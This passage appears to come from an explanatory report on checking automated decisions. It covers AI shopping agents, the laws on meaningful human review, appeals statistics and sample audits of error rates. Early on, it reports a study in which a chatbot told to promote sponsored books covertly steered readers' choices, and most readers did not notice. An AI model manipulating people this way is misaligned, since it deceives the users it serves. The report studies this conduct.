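Agents also differ in how they weigh price against quality. On Kireyev's two-hotel tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393. Neither average is an error, since Phi-4 Mini put more weight on quality and nobody had told it how much to spend. But a customer who gets a pleasant room for $393 has no way of knowing that another agent would usually have booked a cheaper one.

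Sellers can influence an agent with a single sentence in a product description. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) estimated how much more a seller could charge because of such a sentence. The researchers showed models two closely matched products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, the model chose the promoted product at least 95% of the time in six versions of this test, so the sentences looked equally powerful. Yet the price increase needed to cancel the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or about $2 to $21 on a $100 product. The study tested the full set of sentences only on GPT-4o, an older model, and current agents may respond differently.

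People who make the final choice themselves can also fail to notice that they are being steered. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly designated a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored, then asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book. When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of readers chose one. When a chatbot was instructed to promote them, 61.2% did, and adding a "Sponsored" label with a warning made no significant difference. A chatbot that only listed sponsored books first had little effect, so most of the increase came from the conversation itself.

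Only 22% of readers whose chatbot promoted sponsored books without labeling them said they had noticed bias. They were also about as willing as other readers to give up their book for a dollar, so a customer satisfaction survey would not have exposed the steering. The researchers could measure it because they knew which books were sponsored and could compare hundreds of choices.

### Why few appeals can mean many errors

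A refusal is easier to notice than a slightly high price, but most people still don't contest one. Some of the best figures come from US health insurance, although they don't separate denials by software from denials by staff. In 2024, insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance, denied about 85 million claims from providers in their networks. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these denials, about three in every thousand, and insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a right to an independent appeal.

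Appeals are more common, and more successful, when an insurer refuses to approve treatment in advance. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to the US government's health insurance, mainly for older people. In 2024, they fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests for advance approval. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals at least partly succeeded, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026).

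The appeal figures don't show what share of all denials were wrong. About 80% of appeals succeeded, but 88.5% of denials were never appealed, so successful appeals made up only 9.3% of all denials. If every appeal was decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was right, to about 98%, if every unappealed denial was wrong.

A random sample of denials can help estimate how many wrongful ones appeals miss. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the HHS Office of Inspector General had experts examine 250 prior authorization denials that large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. It estimated that 13% of such denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. KFF found that patients appealed only 7.5%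 of denials that year and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded, so patients successfully appealed about 6% of denials. Even if every successful appeal corrected a wrongful denial, about half of the wrongful denials would have stood.

The reversal rate can change for reasons unrelated to accuracy, as the example agency shows. Suppose that every wrong decision leaves someone with too little money, that 10% of these people appeal, and that the agency decides every appeal correctly. A few people whose decisions were right also appeal, and lose.

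| Situation | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against correct decisions | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of decisions wrong; 0.1% of correct ones appealed | 2,000 | 980 | 67% |
| 4% wrong; 0.1% of correct ones appealed | 4,000 | 960 | 81% |
| 2% wrong; 1% of correct ones appealed | 2,000 | 9,800 | 17% |

Doubling the error rate raises the reversal rate only from 67% to 81%. More hopeless appeals cut the reversal rate to 17%, even though the original decisions are no more accurate. In all three situations, 90% of the wrong decisions stand. In practice, errors can also favour the claimant, and people who receive too much seldom appeal.

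The rules for appeals also affect the figures. Among the largest insurers in 2025, 67% of appeals against denials of standard requests for advance approval succeeded in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the HealthCare.gov marketplace (KFF, *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, 2026). One possible reason is that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, so insurers may consider first appeals more carefully. Insurers also do not have to publish the number of appeals behind these percentages, so one that reports a reversal rate of 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none.

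### What complaints still do well

Appeals often supply facts that the original decision lacked. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* examined requests to admit patients to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. Insurers denied 12% of the requests, patients appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. AHIP, the insurers' trade association, objected that the inspector general had ignored a common reason for reversals, which is that doctors' offices often send missing information only after a denial (Connole 2026, *OIG MA Report Draws Health Plan Ire, but Expert Wants Transparency*).

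That is a fair reason not to treat every reversal as an insurer's mistake, but it does not explain all of them. In the 2019 sample, insurers had rejected some requests for lack of documents when the existing medical records were sufficient. In Connole's article, the health policy researcher Miranda Yaver proposes requiring insurers to explain each reversal, which would show whether the denial was wrong from the start or the facts had changed.

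Appeals can also help an overseer decide where to look next. One contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing-facility requests. It denied 14% of them, compared with 11% when insurers decided themselves, and insurers later reversed 97% of its denials that patients appealed. For two other kinds of care after a hospital stay, the reversal rates were 36% and 43% (Henry, in *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage*). Differences like these are a good reason to examine a random sample of the nursing-facility denials first, though they do not give the error rate for any contractor or service.

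Some groups will be missing from this evidence. Yaver points out that older people with cognitive decline may find it especially hard to appeal. Insurers and their contractors denied 40% of nursing-facility requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% for everyone else. An overseer who waited for complaints might hear less from the people most likely to be denied than from others.

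Complaints are most valuable for faults that nobody thought to include among the seeded errors. Suppose the four-weekly pay rule causes 200 of the example agency's 20,000 errors. If 10% of the people affected appeal, the agency receives 20 appeals about the rule. Its ten reviewers, who read 6.4% of cases and catch half of the errors in them, would find about six of the 200 errors. But if the agency settles the appeals without sorting them by cause, it will correct 20 payments and leave the rule in place.

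## Laws that require human review, and how to prove the review was real

Some laws restrict decisions that software makes alone, which encourages organizations to have a person approve each decision before it takes effect. Others let people demand a human review after a decision has gone against them. The example agency would need about 156 reviewers to check every decision properly in advance. Reviewing only the 2,980 decisions that people appealed in the earlier example with a 2% error rate would take 745 hours at 15 minutes each, less than half of one reviewer's year. But the 18,000 wrong decisions that nobody appealed would stand.

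An agency that must have a person review every decision, but has only ten reviewers for a million cases, will be tempted to let them approve cases without examining them. The law therefore needs a way to check whether reviewers actually examined the cases.

### Decisions that are not "solely" automated

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organizations may make such a decision when it is necessary for a contract, a law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Organizations that rely on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

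Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if an employee signs each decision, the organization can argue that the article does not apply. If that argument succeeds, the person affected has no right under Article 22 to ask for human intervention, on the ground that a human has already intervened. EU data protection authorities anticipated this in their 2018 guidance, which warned organizations not to fabricate human involvement and required the person involved to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

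In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice decided a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, which argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the applicant would have had nobody to turn to, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which knew how it was calculated, had not refused the loan.

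After this ruling, a company that sells scores cannot escape Article 22 just because its customer makes the final decision. But the court did not set a threshold for when a customer "draws strongly" on a score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost every case where the applicant had a poor score. The ruling is harder to apply to a bank that refuses 60% of such applicants.

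### The Uber fine

On August 17, 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained to France's data protection authority, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority investigated because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), Uber had temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud, and had temporarily or permanently deactivated those of drivers with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found that no human had intervened in these decisions, which stopped drivers from earning money through the platform.

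Reuters journalist Sterling reported in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems had flagged drivers who seemed to take detours to raise the fare or to accept trips they did not intend to complete. The regulator also found that Uber had not adequately informed the drivers.

Uber said it strongly disagreed and would appeal. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it did not make them permanent without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations of any kind. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it does not show how many drivers the conduct affected. The regulator based the fine on Uber's 2025 turnover.

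This case was legally easier than SCHUFA because the regulator found no human involvement, so it did not have to judge whether a brief look at a screen was enough. Uber and the regulator disagree about whether a person took part in the permanent deactivations. The obvious evidence would be a record of who reviewed each account, when, and what they looked at. The fine came six years after the drivers' complaint, and an appeal may take several more.

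### What newer laws count as real review

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of Britain's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The Act also relaxed the old restriction, so organizations may now generally let software decide alone unless they use sensitive data, such as health records. But they must provide safeguards, including human intervention on request. Ministers can issue regulations on which kinds of involvement are meaningful.

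Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used for hiring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Developers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, which may achieve little if awareness works no better than Mackworth's appeals to his watchers to be especially attentive. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

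California's rules, which take effect on January 1, 2027, apply when software replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment, housing and credit. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, sets out their test of human involvement. The reviewer must:

1. know how to interpret and use the software's output;
2. review and analyse that output together with any other relevant information;
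3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules do not cover a business's software if the business meets all three conditions. Otherwise, it must generally let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision, although some hiring tools are exempt.

Colorado's law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, and covers more software. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies when a system's output "materially influences" an important decision about someone, such as one about a job, a loan, insurance or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome. The law can therefore cover software even when a person makes the final decision.

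The state's attorney general adopted detailed rules on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter article for recruiters, quotes the main provisions. If the software ranks, scores or recommends a person, and the employer looks at the result before or while deciding, the state presumes that the result influenced the decision. To rebut this presumption, an employer can show that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial other information, had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so, and had the necessary authority and expertise. A decision that went against the software's output also counts as evidence against the presumption.

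Of these tests, only Colorado's expressly mentions time. That is an improvement, because even a reviewer with full authority and excellent training may be unable to review a file in 58 seconds.

### How much a score can matter and still escape the rules

The adopted rules are more lenient towards employers than they might have been. In August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) sought public comment on two standards. Under the stricter one, a score was negligible only if its effect was trivial or incidental, however much weight other factors had. The looser one allowed an employer to treat a score as negligible if other information played "a significantly larger role". The evidence that the adopted rules accept is closer to the looser standard, but the rules also require enough time.

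A factor with a small weight can still decide who gets a job. Suppose an employer gives an interview 80% of the weight and a software score 20%. The first candidate gets 80 in the interview and 60 from the software, for a total of 76. The second gets 77 and 90, for a total of 79.6, and is hired. On the interview alone, the first candidate would have been hired. Yet an employer who documented the interviews carefully would still have much of the evidence that the rules accept to show that the score was negligible.

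If an employer succeeds with this argument, the law does not cover the decision, and the rejected candidate loses the right to a human review. California's test has a similar effect. Both states therefore reward employers for involving a person, but if a regulator accepts weak evidence, the candidate gets no real review before the decision and has no right to one afterwards.

The stricter draft standard also accepted as evidence a judgment that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the software's output. Mitchell and colleagues recommended the same practice for people who supervise AI agents. Recording the judgment first prevents the decision-maker from anchoring on the score and lets an employer compare each first judgment with the final decision. Employers can adopt the practice even if no rule mentions it.

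### Review after a decision

When the Colorado law does apply, a person who receives an unfavourable decision can request "meaningful human review", as far as this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be able to change the decision, be trained for the task, and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence and not default to the software's answer. Reading only an AI-written summary of the file would therefore not be enough if the file were available.

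The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) added protections for the reviewer's independence. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The draft prohibited managers from steering the outcome or retaliating. It also banned the use of automated decision tools to assist the review, and according to Staney, the adopted rules keep that ban.

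Two parts of the draft are less convincing. It treated a full reversal of the original decision as a sign that the review was meaningful, but a reversal shows only that the reviewer can disagree, not that the reviewer is right. In the draft's example of a store that refuses someone a credit card, the reviewer can stop after confirming that the software worked properly and that the applicant's credit score was below the threshold. This checks whether the software followed its rule, but it would not reveal a bad rule. Australia's employment department tested its benefit software against its own business rules, and the unlawful cancellations continued.

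It may be some time before anyone enforces Colorado's law. Elon Musk's AI company xAI challenged the earlier version in court, and the US District Court for the District of Colorado issued a *Minute Order* (2026) on April 27 that also covers any replacement law the legislature passed in the same session. Under the order, the attorney general may not investigate or pursue violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request to block the law. This protects employers from enforcement over anything they do in that period, even after it ends. xAI has 28 days from the final adoption of the rules to file its request. The deadline would be December 17 if the adoption on November 19 counts as final, but Staney describes the rules as adopted and not yet final.

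Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and businesses get 60 days to fix a violation. The US Chamber of Commerce still asked for at least twelve more months before the duties begin, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding and that nobody had defined the phrase. The complaint about vagueness is fair, and applicants have as much reason to make it as businesses do, because the attorney general might overlook an employer that never gives its managers time to read applications but doesn't intend to break the law.

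### A checklist for a hiring decision

Together, these laws suggest five things to check: time, independent information, authority, expertise and a record. Colorado's adopted rules include two examples that show how the checks work. In one, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. In the other, the manager hires whoever the software ranked first without checking anything else. The details in the table are illustrative.

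| Check | Evidence to keep | Manager who interviews and sees a score | Manager who takes the top name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Start and end times, and number of candidates | An hour with each candidate | Two minutes with the list |
| Independent information | Work samples, interview notes, a judgment recorded before seeing the score | Notes on every candidate | None |
| Authority to disagree | A written power to depart from the ranking, and cases where managers used it | Can hire any candidate | Can hire any candidate |
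| Expertise | Experience of the job, and training in the tool's limits | Runs the team | Runs the team |
| Record | Reasons specific to each candidate, written at the time | Written before the offer | The ranked list |

Colorado presumes that the score influenced both managers. The first can probably rebut this with evidence of the review, but the second cannot. The second manager also fails California's test because they analysed no other relevant information.

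The second manager still passes two of the five checks, authority and expertise, because a manager has both even on a day when they review nothing. Job descriptions and training certificates therefore show only that staff could have carried out a review. To show that they did, an organization needs evidence about the particular decision, above all the time they spent and the information they used.

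It also matters whose case the manager reviewed. The August draft describes an employer whose software picks ten people to interview from 87 applicants. A manager who carefully interviews all ten has reviewed ten cases. The software had already rejected the other 77, and the interview notes are not evidence that anyone reviewed their applications. Reading those applications for ten minutes each would take about 13 hours. An employer that does not want to spend that time should treat the 77 rejections as decisions by software alone.

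Even in a complete record, a timestamp shows only that a file was open, and the reviewer may have been away from the desk. An employee can also accept the score without reviewing the case and then write plausible reasons for it. None of these tests measures how many errors the reviewer catches, so an organization that wants to know whether its reviews work still has to use seeded errors.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

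Green doubts that better definitions of human review can solve the problem. Of the 41 policies Green surveyed, some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some stress that officials are free to disagree with it, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. All three approaches rely on people to correct the software's mistakes, which Green believes they can't do reliably.

Human review is a weak safeguard for that reason, and Green argues that it also does harm, because the promise of review makes it easier for a government to adopt software that it could not otherwise defend. In 2016, for example, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, when sentencing people. The court reasoned in part that judges remained free to disagree with the score. That freedom makes a judge responsible for the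 sentence, but it does not make the score more accurate or help the judge notice when it is wrong.

The promise of review also shifts blame to the reviewer. When a decision is wrong, the agency and the software company can point to the employee who approved it, even if that employee had no realistic chance of noticing the mistake. Record-keeping rules could make this worse. Colorado's August draft required organizations to keep the reviewer's name, training and written reasons. If an organization also records how many cases it assigned to that reviewer and how much time it allowed, it is harder for managers to blame the reviewer for a workload they set themselves.

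Green would require an agency to justify giving software a part in a decision before it uses an algorithm. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also have to show evidence that people can do it effectively. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without approval through a democratic process.

The example agency could get the evidence from a trial with seeded errors. If reviewers caught 45% of them, the agency could no longer defend a 2% error rate by saying that its staff would find the mistakes. It would have to improve the software, argue openly that the remaining errors are acceptable, or keep making the decisions by hand.

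This is a better starting point than only requiring that a person be involved, but approval can go out of date. A sound approval of Australia's benefit software before the law changed would not have prevented the unlawful cancellations that followed, and HMRC altered its Child Benefit search after the pilot. An agency would need new approval whenever the law, the data or the procedure changed significantly. Green's proposal is also meant for governments. A private employer does not need a public vote to buy a hiring tool, so a legislature would have to give a regulator or another body a similar role in approving such tools.

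### Dignity, exceptions and two kinds of rules

Dignity is another reason to involve a person, besides catching errors. Many people feel that someone about to lose an income or a home should be able to put their case to another human being, who can understand it and has to answer. A person can value such a hearing even if the decision stays the same, so this reason does not depend on how many errors the reviewer catches. But it supports only reviews in which the person affected takes part, and not those in which an official approves a score on a screen in a case the claimant knows nothing about.

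People are also needed to handle exceptions. In another example from Colorado's August draft, a property company's software counts a tenant's past violations of rental agreements, and the company decides not to renew the lease. The data omit the fact that investigations had cleared the tenant of some of these violations. Running the software again would give the same answer, but a reviewer who reads the tenant's evidence can reach a different one. This reviewer has a much easier job than someone who watches a stream of approvals for rare mistakes, because the tenant has already identified the error and supplied the documents.

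Green's evidence is therefore much stronger against routine approval than against review on request. An agency could justify a system before using it, as Green demands, and still offer a hearing to everyone the system refuses.

The law professor Margot Kaminski defended such a combination in *Binary Governance* (2019), a study of how the GDPR regulates algorithms. Kaminski distinguished three reasons for regulating automated decisions: to respect people's dignity, to make sure decisions have legitimate justifications, and to prevent errors and bias. Individual rights, such as the right to contest a decision, mainly serve the first two. To prevent errors and bias, regulators need rules for the whole system, such as impact assessments, audits and internal controls. Companies would do much of this work themselves under a regulator's supervision, because they know their systems best.

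Kaminski argued that each track makes up for weaknesses in the other. Companies that help to write and apply their own rules may bend them in their own favour, and individuals who can demand explanations and challenge decisions provide an outside check. But individual rights correct only the cases that people contest. At the example agency, a duty to examine the cause of the 20 appeals against the four-weekly pay rule would lead the agency to the other 180 errors. Individual challenges are still needed, because an audit that finds a satisfactory error rate does not restore a family's wrongly stopped benefit.

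Colorado's August draft began to connect the two tracks. In one version of the lease example, the tenant's data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time, so the reviewer suspects that the software has malfunctioned. The reviewer must then examine the software, and if it is faulty, the company can correct it and repeat the decision. The example covers only the tenant who asked for a review. If other tenants lost their leases because of the same fault, they would need a separate rule requiring the company to look for them.

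## Measuring error rates from samples

A sample audit can estimate how many of an agency's decisions are wrong, and takes about half of one reviewer's working year. Case-by-case review and complaints don't provide that estimate. Reviewers at the example agency read 6.4% of cases and miss some of the errors in them, and most people who receive a wrong decision never appeal. The audit itself finds few of the errors, so the agency still needs other ways to find and correct them.

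SNAP, the US food-benefit programme for people on low incomes, has relied on sample audits for decades. State agencies decide who qualifies and how much each household receives, while the federal government pays for the benefits. Each state reviews a random sample of its cases, and the US Department of Agriculture rechecks part of that sample. The resulting error rate covers both human and automated decisions. *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, from the policy research organization CBPP, attributes the rate largely to unintentional mistakes by caseworkers and households and to problems with the states' eligibility systems, some of which apply the rules incorrectly.

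### From a definition to a rate

A sample audit has five steps:

1. Write down what counts as an error.
2. Draw cases at random from a list of all decisions.
3. Have reviewers decide each case without seeing the machine's answer.
4. Compare their decisions with the original ones.
5. Report the share that differ, with a margin of error.

The definition of an error can greatly change the measured rate. In fiscal year 2026, SNAP reviewers count a payment as wrong if it is more than $58 too high or too low, according to Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*. The error rate is the total of these overpayments and underpayments divided by all benefits paid, so it measures money rather than cases. If an agency owes 1,000 people $200 each and pays 20 of them $100 too much, it gets 2% of its decisions wrong but misspends only about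 1% of the money.

USDA (2026) reported a national SNAP payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, for fiscal year 2025. Overpayments made up 9.28 percentage points and underpayments 1.33, according to CBPP's *New Data Underscore SNAP Cost Shift’s Harm to Low-Income Families*. APHSA's *What to Know About the SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026) points out that this is not a fraud rate.

An agency also has to choose which date's facts to judge a decision against. SNAP reviewers compare each payment with the household's circumstances in the month they are checking, so a payment can count as an error if those circumstances changed after a caseworker correctly approved the claim. The National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways* criticizes this practice for penalizing caseworkers who failed to predict the future. The practice works for checking whether money went to the right people, but an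 agency that wants to judge its software should use the facts available at the time of the decision.

For the second step, the federal SNAP rule (eCFR, *§ 275.11 Sampling*) recommends taking every kth case after a random start. To draw about 3,000 of its 1,000,000 decisions, the example agency would pick a random number between 1 and 332, start with that decision and take every 332nd one after it. The rule requires every household subject to review to have an equal or known chance of selection. It also forbids states to replace a selected case with another, since they would be tempted to swap difficult cases for easy ones.

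A sample can only measure errors among the decisions it is drawn from. The sample used to calculate SNAP's payment error rate includes only households that receive benefits, so wrongful refusals do not count towards it. States must draw a separate sample of refusals and terminations, but a state could still lower its payment error rate by wrongly refusing people with complicated circumstances.

In the third step, hiding the machine's answer protects reviewers from anchoring on it. They may still need more than the case file, which can itself be wrong. SNAP reviewers interview households and check their circumstances against other sources, according to USDA's *SNAP Quality Control*. Bauer and Schanzenbach cite a USDA estimate of about nine hours per review. At that pace, 3,012 reviews would take 17 of the example agency's reviewers a year. At 15 minutes each, they would take one reviewer half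 a year. Even thorough reviewers will agree with the software if they misread the law the same way it does, as Australian officials did, so someone outside the team should check the legal rules they apply.

### How many cases a sample needs

The number of cases depends on the expected error rate, p, and the margin of error the agency will accept, e:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

To estimate an error rate of 2% to within half a percentage point, the agency needs a sample of 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,012 cases, where 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. At 15 minutes each, reviewing them takes 753 hours. If reviewers find errors in 60 of them, the agency can report that about 1.5% to 2.5% of its decisions are wrong, or 15,000 to 25,000 a year.

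The size of the caseload hardly affects the sample needed. An agency with ten million decisions would need almost the same number of cases, and one with 100,000 would still need about 2,924. Halving the margin of error, however, takes four times as many cases. If the agency spreads its 3,012 cases evenly over the year, each month's 251 cases have a margin of about 1.7 points, so a manager who reacts to every monthly rise or fall will mostly be reacting to chance.

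A smaller sample may be enough to show that errors are rare. Under the rule of three, if reviewers find no errors in n cases, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding no errors in 50 cases shows only that the rate is below about 6%, while finding none in 300 puts it below about 1%. If 1% of decisions were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. Reviewing 300 cases at 15 minutes each takes 75 hours. The rule applies only when reviewers find no errors, and a single error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%.

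### Small groups and unrepresentative cases

An accurate overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 1% of claims at the example agency come from people who are paid every four weeks. A random sample of 3,012 cases contains about 30 of them. If reviewers find three errors in those 30, the group's true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Even if they find none, the rate could be almost 10%.

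The agency can solve this with stratified sampling, drawing a separate random sample from each group. If it reviews a random 1,000 of the group's 10,000 decisions and finds 100 errors, it can report an error rate of 10%, give or take about two points. The review takes another 250 hours.

The agency must then weight the results by each group's share of all decisions. Suppose it also finds 60 errors in 3,000 cases from everyone else. Adding the samples together gives 160 errors in 4,000 cases, or 4%, which is too high because the small group supplied a quarter of the sample but accounts for only 1% of decisions. The correct overall rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or 2.08%.

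Cases that have already attracted attention can't replace a random sample. In the earlier example with a 2% error rate, the agency reversed 67% of the decisions that people appealed. A manager who mistook this for the error rate would overstate it more than thirtyfold. Checking only decisions that the software has flagged as doubtful would also overstate it. If reviewers have already corrected the cases being audited, the audit will understate the software's error rate.

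### Correcting for reviewers who make mistakes

Reviewers who overlook errors make the measured rate too low, and those who object to correct decisions make it too high. If the agency knows how often its reviewers do each, it can correct the rate with a formula that the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

true error rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (detection rate + specificity − 1)

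The observed rate is the share of sampled decisions that reviewers call wrong. The detection rate is the share of wrong decisions they catch, and specificity is the share of correct decisions they accept.

Suppose a test with seeded errors has shown that the agency's reviewers catch 45% of errors and accept 99.5% of correct decisions. In the sample of 3,012, they call 42 decisions wrong, or 1.39%. The corrected error rate is (0.0139 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.45 + 0.995 − 1), which is 0.0089 / 0.445, or 2%. The sample therefore contained about 60 errors, of which the reviewers caught 27 and missed 33. They also objected to 15 correct decisions.

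When errors are rare, the answer depends heavily on specificity, because nearly all the decisions that reviewers see are correct. With the same observed rate and detection rate, the formula gives:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 3.1% |
| 99.5% | 2.0% |
| 99% | 0.9% |
| 98% | −1.4% |

A negative error rate is impossible, so the last row shows that the assumed figures don't fit what the reviewers found. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such results can arise when the reviewers' accuracy was tested on cases unlike those in the main study. The agency's seeded-error test could cause this problem because it includes correct decisions chosen for their difficulty, and reviewers probably object to those more often than to ordinary ones. To measure specificity, the agency needs a large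 set of ordinary correct decisions.

Edwards and colleagues show how uncertain a corrected figure can be. In a survey of pregnant women in East Africa, 12 of 225 rapid HIV tests were positive, or 5.3%. Correcting for the test's accuracy reduced this to 2.4%, but with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true rate could have been several times higher. Most of the uncertainty arose because the researchers had estimated the test's specificity from only 32 people without HIV. The method for calculating the margin of error also matters, and the interval Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly, according to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*.

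The correction also makes the estimate less precise. Even if the agency knew its reviewers' accuracy exactly, 3,012 cases would give a margin of error of about 0.9 points instead of 0.5. To restore the 0.5-point margin, it would need to review about 10,600 cases, which would take 2,660 hours. For slightly more time, it could spend an hour on each of the original 3,012 cases, and it would hardly need the correction if the longer reviews were nearly always right.

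### Reserving some cases for people

A sample audit re-examines decisions that the software has already made. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) propose that agencies also reserve a random set of cases for people to decide without the software, which they call prospective benchmarking. Because these cases are chosen at random, the two groups are alike on average. If the software's group consistently has more refusals or more successful appeals, the software is the likely reason.

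Engstrom and Ho argue that new systems can weaken accountability when administrators choose their own performance measures and have no clear baseline. Their example is Sunnyvale, a California city famous in the 1990s for measuring its services. When its performance index fell, the city changed the weights, and when that did not help, it dropped the overall measure. An agency that continues to have people make some of the decisions has a baseline that is harder to redefine.

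If the software refuses 20% of claims and caseworkers refuse 18%, the difference alone doesn't show whether the software is too strict or the caseworkers are too lenient. To find out, the agency can ask other reviewers to judge a group of cases decided by the software and a group decided by caseworkers, without telling them who decided each case. The agency needs about 3,800 cases from each group to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 3%.

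The example agency could therefore reserve 4,000 cases a year, or 0.4% of the total, for staff to decide by hand. At 30 minutes a case, this would take 2,000 hours. Judging 4,000 cases from each group would take another 2,000, bringing the total to the work of two and a half reviewers. The agency would get a measure that it can update every year, and some of its staff would stay practised at calculating benefits by hand.

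Using a lottery to decide whether a person or a machine handles a claim may seem unfair, because one may be slower or less accurate. The defence is that nobody knows at first which is better, which is also how doctors justify randomized trials of new treatments. This defence gets weaker as results come in. If caseworkers turn out to get 4% of cases wrong and the software 2%, an agency that continues the lottery knowingly causes 80 extra errors a year among the reserved cases. It could prevent many of them by also running the software on those cases, hiding its answers from the caseworkers, and having a senior official settle any disagreement before the decision takes effect. These claimants might still wait longer than others.

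### How states distorted the SNAP samples

An agency can draw a random sample correctly and then distort the result. In 2015, federal officials inspected quality control in eight states and found biased practices in all of them, according to an internal USDA memo, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Fiscal Year 2015 Quality Control Error Rate*. By May 2016 they had visited 21 states and found bias in all but Idaho.

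States commonly gave extra scrutiny only to cases in which a reviewer had found an error. Rechecking only those cases can remove errors from the count but can never add any that the first reviewer missed. Dropping cases with errors from the sample also lowers the rate. If the example agency's sample contains 60 errors and a manager finds reasons to drop 20 of those cases, the measured rate falls from 2% to 1.3% even though the decisions have not improved.

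Virginia's social services department admitted to both practices in a settlement (Department of Justice, *Virginia Department of Social Services Agrees to Pay $7.1 Million*, 2017). A consultant had trained its reviewers to "use whatever means necessary" to find a decision correct and, if they could not, to look for a reason to drop the case. Reviewers told their supervisors that the methods were biased and broke federal rules, but the quality control manager pressured and intimidated them into complying. The state then received federal bonuses for its low error rates.

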